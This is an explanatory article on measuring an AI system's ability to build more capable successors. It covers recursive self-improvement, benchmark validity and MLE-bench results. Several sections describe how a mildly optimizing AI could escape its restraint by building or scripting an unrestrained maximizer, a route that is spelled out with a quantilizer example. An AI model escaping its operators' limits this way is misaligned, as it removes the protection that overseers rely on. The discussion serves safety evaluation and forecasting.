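# Measuring an AI system's ability to design more capable optimizers

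## What ability is being measured, and why does it matter?

Successor-building ability is an AI system's ability to produce another AI system more capable than a stated reference system. The successor might be a model the builder trained from scratch, an existing model it trained further, or a better version of the software in which a model runs. For decades researchers could only speculate about this ability. They can now study it empirically, because AI systems can write training code, run experiments, read the results and return a working model.

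Forecasters are interested in an AI system's ability to design more capable optimizers because they want to know whether AI systems will speed up AI development, and by how much. Safety researchers want to know whether a system with deliberate restraints on its behaviour could escape them by building a system that has none. Both groups must first define "more capable", then infer the ability from performance on tasks, because nobody can measure it by looking inside a system.

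### Optimizers, agents and successors

An optimizer is a system that searches for and brings about outcomes that rank high on some objective. A chess program is an optimizer over a very narrow range. A language model told to fix a bug, which keeps editing code until the tests pass, is a broader one. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for the rule that slightly adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after each batch of training data. Adam, the most familiar of these rules, reduces a single error figure during training but doesn't plan or act in the world, so "training optimizer" is a better name for it. An agent that invents an improvement on Adam has made a better tool, but it still has to train a system with that tool to produce a successor.

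Tests of successor-building are tests of agents. An agent is a language model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it run code over many steps. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of scored tasks, for the design of training methods. It treats the model, the harness and the reasoning effort (a setting for how much computation the model spends before it acts) as a single unit, because nobody can run a model without some framework around it. On this view, the claim "model X cannot train a better model" is incomplete without the harness and the effort setting.

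A successor here means any AI system that another AI system designed, trained or substantially improved. An agent that rewrites its own harness and then solves more problems has produced a successor, even though its underlying model is unchanged.

### How a modern AI system comes into being

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the construction of an agent into six layers and sets one task for each. This list is a good outline of the work involved.

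In pre-training, the first stage, the network starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't follow instructions reliably. In the small version that Zhou and colleagues use, an agent has 12 hours and four GPUs, the chips on which most AI training runs, to train a language model from scratch. A larger model gets through less text in that time, so the agent has to balance model size against the amount of text. Engineering skill helps because faster code leaves room for a larger model.

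Mid-training continues training the base model on a chosen mixture of data, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, to prepare it for the next stage. Most of the builder's decisions at this stage are about data. The benchmark provides roughly 700 billion tokens, far more than anyone could use in 12 hours on four GPUs. Each small trial to find a good mixture also leaves less time for the main run.

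Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Engineers may train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or let it attempt tasks and reward success (reinforcement learning). In the benchmark's version, the model issues commands in a terminal, an automatic checker tests whether it has solved the task, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

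The remaining layers don't change the weights. Inference means running the finished model, and a good inference engine gets more answers per hour from the same chips. The harness comes next, followed by cluster orchestration, which means sharing a pool of machines among many models. These layers also affect the training stages. Reinforcement learning needs the model to generate many attempts, so a slow inference engine slows training.

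Even this list leaves out deciding what kind of system is worth building, obtaining the chips, and judging whether the result is any good.

### Two reasons to measure it

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the older of the two reasons in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In his abstract, he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess what principles they would use. This loop, in which each system builds a better one that then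 builds the next, is now called recursive self-improvement.

The argument leaves open how large each step is. Suppose the first round yields one unit of improvement and every later round yields half as much as the one before. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never passes 2, so there is no explosion. If each round instead yields slightly more than the last, the total grows without limit, yet better machines build better machines in both cases. The argument also starts from a machine that beats people at everything, but a real agent may write excellent GPU code and choose poor research questions. A forecaster therefore needs to measure how good the current builder is at each part of the job and how much each generation gains.

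Chi and colleagues argue that successor-building deserves separate attention from other useful work that AI does for a laboratory because when a system improves the process that produces its successor, the successor inherits the improvement. An agent that finds a better training method helps every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent, whereas an agent that clears a backlog of bugs helps the laboratory once. One of their examples is Adam, an optimizer that researchers developed once and have benefited from ever since.

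Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The second reason for measurement comes from one attempt to build in that docility.

Objectives are hard to write down completely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced work by its research fellow Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market whose objective doesn't include avoiding a market crash. This omission matters more the harder the system optimizes. A mild optimizer is designed to pursue its objective only to a limited degree, so that a small mistake in the objective has only small effects.

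Taylor's version is the quantilizer. Suppose a trusted source, perhaps a model of how competent employees behave, would come up with 1,000 equally likely plans for a task. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 ranks these plans by the objective, keeps the best hundredth, and picks one of those ten at random. The plan will probably be good, and it will also be one a competent employee might have chosen. Taylor proved that its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of relying on the source itself, here a factor of 100. A maximizer, by contrast, searches all possible plans and takes the top one, however strange.

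MIRI points out a problem with this kind of restraint in satisficers, systems that look for any option above some threshold of success. A satisficer could build a maximizer to do the job, which is a very effective way to clear the threshold. The restraint applies to the satisficer's own choices, but nothing extends it to the systems the satisficer builds.

MIRI has a partial answer for the quantilizer. If the trusted source would almost never delegate to a maximizer, neither will a quantilizer that draws from it. But this depends on the source, and MIRI itself warns that how one specifies it matters a great deal. For example, a quantilizer that works on machine learning might use a model of machine-learning engineers as its trusted source, and those engineers routinely train powerful new models.

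A cruder proposal is to rely on the mild optimizer's weakness, which avoids the problem of the source. A system that lacks the skill to build a strong successor cannot lose its protection by building one, whatever its trusted source contains, so its operators may regard it as safe from this failure while it remains too weak. The proposal is attractive because it needs no new theory, but it does need evidence that the system lacks the skill. That evidence is harder to get than the forecaster's estimate, because the operator has to know the best the system could do under favourable conditions, while a forecaster can work with a typical result and a margin of error.

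### When is one optimizer more capable than another?

Two well-known definitions are meant to give a general answer. How they fail in practice explains the habits of the people who run tests.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

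- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything it has seen so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
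- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the universal intelligence of the agent, is the sum of its expected rewards over all these environments, each with the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

The weight halves with every extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. They give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that habitually chooses the polynomial will do badly in simple environments, which will lower its score.

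The measure favors breadth over depth. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which earns a high reward in one environment of small weight and little anywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward ranks above it. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment at once, ranks highest. This ordering is sensible for general intelligence but gives an odd result for successor-building. An agent that could do nothing except train superb models would rank near Deep Blue, though it is the kind of agent that forecasters and safety researchers most want to know about.

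The weights make this worse. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones below. A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters. A description of a working research cluster would be far longer, and even a 100-bit environment has a weight below one part in 10³⁰. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* also objects that the score depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can reorder the agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones.

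Nobody can calculate this number, because no general procedure exists for finding $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment $\mu$, and because the sum covers infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter make a similar point and suggest approximating the measure by testing the agent in a finite sample of randomly generated environments.

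They also defend defining something that nobody can measure exactly, with an argument that applies well beyond their own formula. A random sequence, in the strict mathematical sense, has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a finite list of tests. If "random" simply meant "passes these tests", anyone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and we would have to call it random. It is better to keep the strong definition and admit that the tests fall short of it. Defining successor-building ability as a high score on a particular benchmark would create the same problem.

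The other definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target the optimizer hit. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by the optimizer's own preferences. Count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction:

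$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes, an optimizer that brings about the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If it brings about only the fourth best, four outcomes are at least as good, so the target is 1 in 256, which is 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the target.

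This closely fits the idea of an optimizer and works for any objective, but someone has to specify the possible outcomes and how likely each would be without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposals of this kind, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, meaning what one would expect if the system did nothing or took some standard action. For an agent that trains models, the choice of default largely determines the score. Any competently trained model is extremely improbable if the default is a network with random weights, but if the default is the spread of results that human teams get with the same equipment, a model in the best quarter of that spread scores 2 bits.

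A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* raises another difficulty by comparing two tasks, each with an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, every digit must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet most people would call this task harder, since a few lines of code are enough for the first. Yudkowsky answered that the first task is harder for a blind search that can only submit strings and be told yes or no. He added that people find it easy because they have already spotted the short program without noticing any effort. That seems right, and it means that the measure depends on how many strings qualify and is a poor guide to the skill a given searcher needs to find one.

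Another comment describes a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, but nobody would call him cleverer. Large amounts of computing hardware give an AI system roughly the same kind of advantage. An agent with 10,000 GPUs will train a better model than the same agent with four. One could divide the bits by the resources used, but then somebody has to decide how to weigh chips, time and electricity against each other. Yudkowsky accepted that exact values can't be obtained for the vast majority of real problems, and offered the idea as a gold standard to reason with.

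So evaluators use rougher measures. The simplest is a benchmark score. The builder produces a model, and evaluators count how many problems the model answers correctly from a fixed set that the builder has not seen. This score is easy to obtain, but it only measures performance on those problems.

Combined indices aim for more breadth by putting several tasks on one scale. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark combines six tasks, with raw units ranging from prediction error to simulated income per GPU-hour, into one "Singularity-Index". Chi and colleagues place each of their ten tasks on a scale where 0 stands for a model that knows nothing about the task, 0.1 for the result of the existing training method and 1 for a perfect score. Scores on such a scale depend on how the raw results are converted. One of the ten tasks uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, on which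 1 is perfect. A submission that cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 covered 71% of the distance to perfection on the raw scale, but 30% on a logarithmic scale, which Chi and colleagues argue is the correct one for this quantity.

Of the substitute measures, the compute saved for equal performance is the most directly relevant to forecasts. Suppose the old method needs 1,000 GPU-hours to bring a model to a certain score and the new one needs 400. The laboratory can then get 2.5 times as much from the same hardware, at least for that kind of run. Chi and colleagues describe a better training method as a better exchange rate between compute and capability. The comparison only works where both methods can reach the same score, and a saving on small models may shrink or vanish on large ones.

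### More capable than what?

All these quantities compare a product with a reference system, which reports of AI systems that "improve AI" often leave vague. Three reference systems are common: the model the builder started from, an equivalent that people built, and the builder itself.

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent is given a small base model, a few GPUs and one night to make the model better at programming. All the models then take the same hidden test of 100 problems.

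| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Small base model, before the work | 12 |
| Same model after the agent's training | 31 |
| Same model after a human team's training, with equal time and hardware | 35 |
| The agent itself | 78 |

The agent raised its starting model's score from 12 to 31, slightly short of the human team's result. The agent itself scores 78, so the model it trained is a much weaker programmer than the agent. One could truthfully report that an AI system had more than doubled another model's performance, but no loop of self-improvement would have begun, because nobody would choose the new model over the agent to do the next round of building.

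The three comparisons are not successive levels of achievement, since an agent can produce a model better than itself while doing worse than human designers. For example, a much weaker agent, one that solves only 40 problems itself, might receive a large base model and a published recipe. If it follows the recipe clumsily, it might get a model that solves 55 problems, where a human team would have got 60. Most of the credit would belong to whoever made the base model and wrote the recipe, but the agent would still have produced a model that solves more problems than it can.

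Comparing the new model with the starting model is the easiest test and the least informative, since almost any competent further training on relevant data will produce some gain. Comparing it with a human-built equivalent is more demanding, but how demanding depends on who built the equivalent. Chi and colleagues rerun the training method already in each research repository, with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator as the agent's version, and they state that they are making no claim about what a human expert could achieve. Zhou and colleagues compare against mature software that large engineering communities have developed over years.

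The hardest comparison to test is between a system and the AI that built it, because frontier models are expensive to produce and tests have to be affordable. In Zhou and colleagues' mid-training task, frontier agents train a model with about one billion parameters, and the score does not compare that model with the agent that trained it. Their harness task comes closer to this comparison, because agents write a coding harness from scratch and the human-built reference is Claude Code, the harness in which some of those agents run.

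Good's argument depends on comparing a successor with its builder at designing AI systems. A successor that was better than its builder at programming puzzles but worse at designing AI systems would end the loop after one round. Comparing the successor with human-built equivalents is relevant to a more modest kind of acceleration, in which agents take over engineers' work and do it faster or more cheaply without ever building agents better than themselves. Neither comparison quite fits the worry about mild optimizers. A quantilizer that built a maximizer only as skilled as itself would already have lost the protection of its limit on optimization, because the maximizer would apply the same skill without that limit.

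## What would a valid test have to capture?

Every comparison between a successor and a reference system relies on scores, but a score earned in a few hours on a few GPUs is only indirect evidence of the ability that forecasters and safety researchers care about. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, which also can't be observed directly. They call such a quality a construct, and they developed many of the methods AI evaluators now use to decide whether a score measures what people think it does.

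### Criteria and constructs

The easiest way to check a test is to compare it with something people already trust. An employer might give applicants a test with wooden blocks because the scores may predict how well they will do the job. To find out, the employer records their later job performance and computes its correlation with the scores, a number that is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores agree with an independent measure, called the criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the source of the block example, distinguishes predictive validity, where the criterion is measured after the test, from concurrent validity, where both are measured at about the same time.

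The obvious criterion for successor-building is whether an agent, given a frontier laboratory's chips, builds a better system than the laboratory's current one. Testing this would cost too much to repeat across many agents, and an operator who fears the result has good reason not to try it at all.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases like this, in which no criterion and no agreed set of tasks fully defines the quality. Suppose that scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A researcher can use X to predict sweating without a theory. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. If X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly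 at all with vocational aims, then ambition looks like a poor explanation.

A theory of anxiety determines which of these correlations one should expect. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations a nomological network, and they argue that a construct has no clear meaning without one. Such a network barely exists for AI, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel, et al., 2025) describes an explicit one as a missing piece. One can at least state a few expected relations for successor-building. An agent with more of the ability should train better models than a weaker agent on several kinds of task, make good use of extra compute, and keep its lead when someone changes the grading software. These predictions are useful because any of them could turn out to be false.

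Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching. When coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test looks like a fair measure of intellectual functioning if their schoolwork also improves, and a poor one if it doesn't. A laboratory can similarly coach its AI agents by training them on tasks that resemble a benchmark. A higher benchmark score is then good evidence only if the agents also get better at the laboratory's own model-building work.

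### The same ability, measured in different ways

A single correlation between two tests can mislead because it can reflect the tests' formats as well as their subjects. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method. It recommends measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Convergent evidence means that measures of the same trait correlate across different methods. Discriminant evidence means that a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of other traits.

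A discouraging example comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits.

| Correlation between | Value |
|---|---|
| Courtesy and honesty, both from classmates' ratings | 0.74 |
| Honesty from classmates' ratings and honesty from the word test | 0.12 |
| Courtesy from classmates' ratings and courtesy from the word test | 0.13 |

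The two ratings correlated with each other far more strongly than either did with the other method's measure of the same trait. The 0.74 correlation may mostly reflect how children rate classmates they like, but anyone who had seen only that figure might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

An AI agent's test score depends a good deal on the test method, including the harness, the time limit and the automatic grader. Two benchmarks that share these features will tend to rank agents in the same order, partly because of the shared features. Agreement between a timed benchmark and a very different measure, such as the judgement of engineers who have worked with the same agents for a month, would be much stronger evidence that the benchmark measures the agents' ability.

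Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) reduces the ways a test can fail to two. The test can leave out part of the ability (construct under-representation), or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the ability (construct-irrelevant variance). The second problem can make scores too low, as when a history exam is written in difficult prose and the test-taker reads poorly, or too high, as when a musician taking a sight-reading exam already knows the piece.

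If an AI agent fails a training task because it cannot parse the cluster's unusual error messages, its score will understate its ability to design optimizers. If its training data included a solution to the task, its score will overstate that ability. A score that is too high may lead a forecaster to expect faster AI progress than actually occurs, while one that is too low may falsely reassure an operator who is relying on the system being weak.

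It isn't always clear what counts as irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, a test of whether an agent understands training methods should exclude strange error messages, but a test of whether it could build a successor unaided should probably include them, because real clusters produce them all the time.

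### What benchmark designers do in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how well language-model benchmarks meet these standards. The team started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used a keyword search, screening by a language model and a manual check to narrow these to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then examined those papers.

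| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Of those definitions, contested ones | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that treat their subject as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Benchmarks whose designers give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Benchmarks whose designers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The bar for "evidence" was low, since it included designers' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review covers peer-reviewed conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that AI companies published themselves and the 2026 benchmarks for building AI systems.

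Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data. They should also use statistics to compare models, study the errors models make, and argue openly for the test's validity. For choosing tasks, Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark built from it won't show how well models handle large ones. Benchmarks for model-building may also fail to show how well models handle larger problems if designers choose only those that fit on a few GPUs.

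Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Salaudeen and colleagues take a more forgiving approach, which starts from the claim someone wants to make. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, concluding that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra requires only a small inference, but concluding that it reasons like a human expert requires a very large one. The larger the inference, the more evidence the claim needs, so an imperfect test can still support a modest claim.

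An agent's success at post-training a small model could be used to support three claims, which require different evidence. The claim that the agent will do well on new tasks of the same type requires evidence that the tested tasks are representative and that the result holds under slightly different conditions. The claim that it will do well at a laboratory's routine post-training jobs requires criterion validity, which the laboratory can check by keeping records of how the agent does on those jobs. The claim that it can build a system more capable than itself is about a construct, so it requires the full convergent and discriminant evidence that psychologists ask for.

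Messick treats every kind of evidence as part of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the kinds separate, because a test can predict something useful even when people disagree about what it measures. This is reasonable for forecasters, provided that the scores do predict faster progress. It is less suitable for the operator of a mild optimizer, because a relation that held for past systems may fail for a new one, and without a theory of why it held, the operator has little basis for judging whether it will hold again.

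*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis by one of Bean's co-authors, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between two groups was 0.64, so models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. A standard statistical model attributed 72% of the variation that the scores share to a single factor, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns concludes that the "general ability" earlier researchers found in language models was mostly model size.

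That conclusion slightly overstates the results. Parameter count explained about 47% of the variation in the factor, and when Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation only fell to 0.48. Something besides size also makes good models good at many things, perhaps better training data or the format that all 19 groups share. Kearns also offers a statistical model that takes size into account. Its average error in predicting scores on an unseen group of puzzles was 1.16, against 1.47 for the best rival, but chance could easily have produced that difference.

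The broad pattern makes it hard to isolate the ability to build a successor. If a benchmark of model-building skill ranks agents in much the same order as a general reasoning quiz, it gives no evidence of a separate ability. The benchmark might still be useful, since general ability may be most of what building a successor takes, but the quiz would measure that ability and be cheaper to run.

### The parts of the job

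Bean and colleagues advise test designers to measure the components of a composite ability separately. Building a successor has at least eight components. A laboratory that wants a better programming model would encounter them in roughly this order.

A team improving a model has to choose a direction, for example by deciding whether the model would gain more from better pre-training text or from more practice in a terminal. If no existing technique is good enough, the team has to invent one. It then assembles data, which includes collecting practice problems and discarding broken ones, and writes the training code. Running the code at scale raises problems that small trials don't, such as chips that fail during a run that lasts weeks. Compute is scarce throughout, so the team must divide it between small experiments and the main run. It also has to judge evidence, for instance whether a two-point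 gain is real or comes from a lucky random seed. Finally, it must decide when to stop, or when to abandon a direction that has already used up a month.

Existing tests fall into four families. In engineering tasks, the agent gets a defined machine-learning problem with a fixed measure of success. In replication tasks, it tries to reproduce the results of a published paper. In end-to-end training tasks, such as the three training tasks of Zhou and colleagues, it gets chips, time and perhaps a base model, and must produce a trained model. In method-invention tasks, such as those of Chi and colleagues, it tries to improve the training method itself. The marks below are judgements about a typical test in each family, and individual benchmarks differ.

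| Part of the job | Engineering | Replication | End-to-end training | Method invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | No | No | No | Partly |
| Inventing a method | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Assembling data | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Writing the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running it at scale | No | No | Partly | No |
| Dividing scarce compute | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
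| Judging evidence | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Deciding when to stop or turn back | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

Every family of tests covers coding, but almost none covers choosing a research direction, because automatic grading needs a goal set in advance. Large-scale experiments are also nearly absent because they are expensive. These gaps are what Messick called construct under-representation, where a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure, and more tests of the same design won't fill them.

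"Partly" is generous in the row for judging evidence. An agent in a benchmark has to compare its own experiments, but a hidden test measures the quality of its final product. A laboratory that trains a new frontier model has no such test. Its staff have to work out what the new model can do and whether their evaluations still measure anything. That may be the hardest part of the job when the model is better than its builders in some respects.

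### A better language model may not be a stronger optimizer

Even full marks in every row would not close the gap between what most of these tests reward and building a more capable successor. A more capable optimizer is better at bringing about outcomes, but many tests score the product on how well it predicts text or answers questions. Lower prediction error makes a base model a better language model, but a base model alone does not act to bring about outcomes.

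Arguably, the difference hardly matters in practice, because engineers routinely turn base models into agents, and a better base usually makes a better agent. Kearns's data partly support this, since models that are good at one kind of puzzle are usually good at others. In his preferred statistical model, one factor loads mainly on puzzles where the solver has to track several changes in sequence, which seems like something an agent needs. That factor shows up mostly in the largest models.

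But this support is weaker than it looks, because all 19 groups of puzzles come from one benchmark with a common format, largely multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske would class the correlations between them with the same-method correlations that misled people about courtesy and honesty. Even within that format, two of the groups correlated at only 0.11. None of the puzzles requires a model to work towards a goal for hours, recover from its mistakes or notice that its plan has stopped working. To show that scores on questions predict scores on long tasks, someone would have to test the same models on both in a common harness. Zhou and colleagues' post-training task comes closer than most, because the trained model has to act in a terminal.

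Conversely, a system can become a stronger optimizer without any improvement in its language model. Suppose a quantilizer that picks at random from the best ten of 1,000 plans writes a short program that draws 1,000 plans from the same trusted source and always takes the top one. On Yudkowsky's measure, the quantilizer achieves about 8 bits on average and the program about 10. Taylor's bound on the expected cost rises from 100 times that of the trusted source to 1,000 times, and it would rise further if the program drew more plans. Building this less restrained successor took no training data, no GPUs for training and hardly any research skill.

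An operator who relies on a mild optimizer's weakness needs to know whether the system could train a better model, and also whether it could put an existing model into a program that optimizes harder. The second is probably much easier, but a benchmark that scores trained models would miss it entirely, and the four families were designed mainly with the first in mind.

### Do good scores on the parts add up?

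Suppose that an agent succeeds at each of the eight parts 90% of the time. If a project needs all eight to succeed, and success at one part has no bearing on success at another, the chance that the whole project works is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

An agent that scores very well on every component test would then fail at more than half of its projects. To succeed at 90% of them, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% on each part.

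The calculation depends on independence, and without that assumption the same eight scores are compatible with very different results. If the failures never fell in the same project, they would spoil 80% of projects and leave 20% intact. If they always fell in the same projects, 90% would succeed. The exact rule multiplies conditional probabilities, where $A_k$ means that part $k$ succeeds:

$$P(\text{all eight}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_8 \mid A_1, \ldots, A_7)$$

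Each factor is the chance that a part succeeds given that all earlier parts did. A component test measures the slightly different chance that a part succeeds when the test's designers supply its inputs.

The true figure is probably above 43%, for two reasons. First, some projects are easier than others. If half of an agent's projects are easy, with a 99% chance of success at each part, and half are hard, with an 81% chance, the average for each part is still 90%, but about 55% of the projects succeed. Second, agents can repair their mistakes. If the agent notices half of its failures and gets one more try at each, its chance of success rises to 94.5% for each part and about 64% for the whole project.

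Other effects lower the figure. In a component test, somebody has checked that the data are clean and the method is sound. In a real project, the agent works with its own data and method, which may be good enough to pass but still have flaws that make the next part harder. If this lowered the chance of success at each part from 90% to 85%, only 27% of projects would succeed. Repair is also less dependable than the 64% implies, because the agent has to judge evidence well to notice a failure, and one that judges it badly will miss its failures in all the other parts.

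Kearns's correlations compare different models and show that a model which is good at one kind of puzzle tends to be good at another. They don't show whether a single agent's failures tend to fall in the same project, which affects whether its success rates on the parts can be multiplied to estimate its success on whole projects. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every part could have failures that cluster in a few projects or are spread across many. The correlations would help if the 90% were an average over many agents, because strong agents would succeed at nearly everything, weak ones would fail often, and more projects would succeed than the simple product suggests. For one agent, the evidence would have to come from logs of complete projects in which somebody graded each part separately.

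The eight scores may not be the right kind of probability. A benchmark score of 90% could mean that the agent fails one time in ten at any task, in which case another attempt will probably work. It could also mean that the agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, however often it tries. If every successor project contains a task of that unsolved type, the agent's chance of success is zero.

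Researchers also rarely rely on a single attempt. If each attempt has a 43% chance of success, three independent attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one success. For a forecaster, making three attempts triples the compute needed and reduces the acceleration. This matters less to an operator, who has to worry about even a system that succeeds only occasionally, as long as the system can tell which of its attempts worked.

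## What do machine-learning engineering tasks show?

In an engineering task, an evaluator gives an agent some data or a working program, a metric, a time limit and a fixed amount of hardware. The agent writes code, runs it to train a model or time a program, looks at the result and tries again until it submits something or runs out of time. A grading program then scores the submission.

Raw scores come in different units, such as classification accuracy or the seconds a program takes to run, so designers compare each result with a reference. MLE-bench uses the rankings of past human competitors, RE-Bench uses the results of experts who worked on the same problems, and Anthropic's training-code task uses the speed of the original program.

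### Kaggle competitions and their medals

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The subjects range from whale calls to the degradation of mRNA vaccines. The OpenAI team estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the competitions in under two hours, not counting model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer.

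For each competition, the agent gets a description, the data and a machine with one GPU, and has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. It may not fill in the file from its own knowledge, so it has to train a separate model to make the predictions. The grader ranks the result against the original leaderboard and applies Kaggle's medal rules. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in a competition with 1,000 teams or more, and in the top 40% in one with fewer than 250.

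The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so a perfect score would be remarkable. Agents have an advantage over human competitors because they can use methods that didn't exist when many of the competitions ran, but the humans had the advantage of time, often weeks or months.

In the first results, from October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions. It ran in AIDE, a harness written for Kaggle tasks that keeps prompting the model to improve its best program. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions in AIDE, 4.4% in one general-purpose harness and 0.8% in another, so its score varied tenfold depending on the harness. The agents also managed resources badly. They ran commands that used up the machine's memory. Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a second GPU and, in the logs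 they read, found no attempt to use it.

Scores have since quadrupled. The public leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository has entries up to February 2026, and *ScienceFlow* (2026) and *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) report higher scores.

| Date | System | Medal rate | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | o1-preview in AIDE | 16.9% | 24 hours | Chan and colleagues |
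| May 2025 | o3 in AIRA-dojo | 31.6% | 24 hours | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in ML-Master 2.0 | 56.4% | 24 hours | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview in MLEvolve | 61.3% | 12 hours | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | 70.2% | 24 hours | *ScienceFlow* |
| Late 2026 | Pro² Agent | 70.7% | 24 hours | Chen and colleagues |
| Late 2026 | Pro² Agent | 76.0% | 48 hours | Chen and colleagues |

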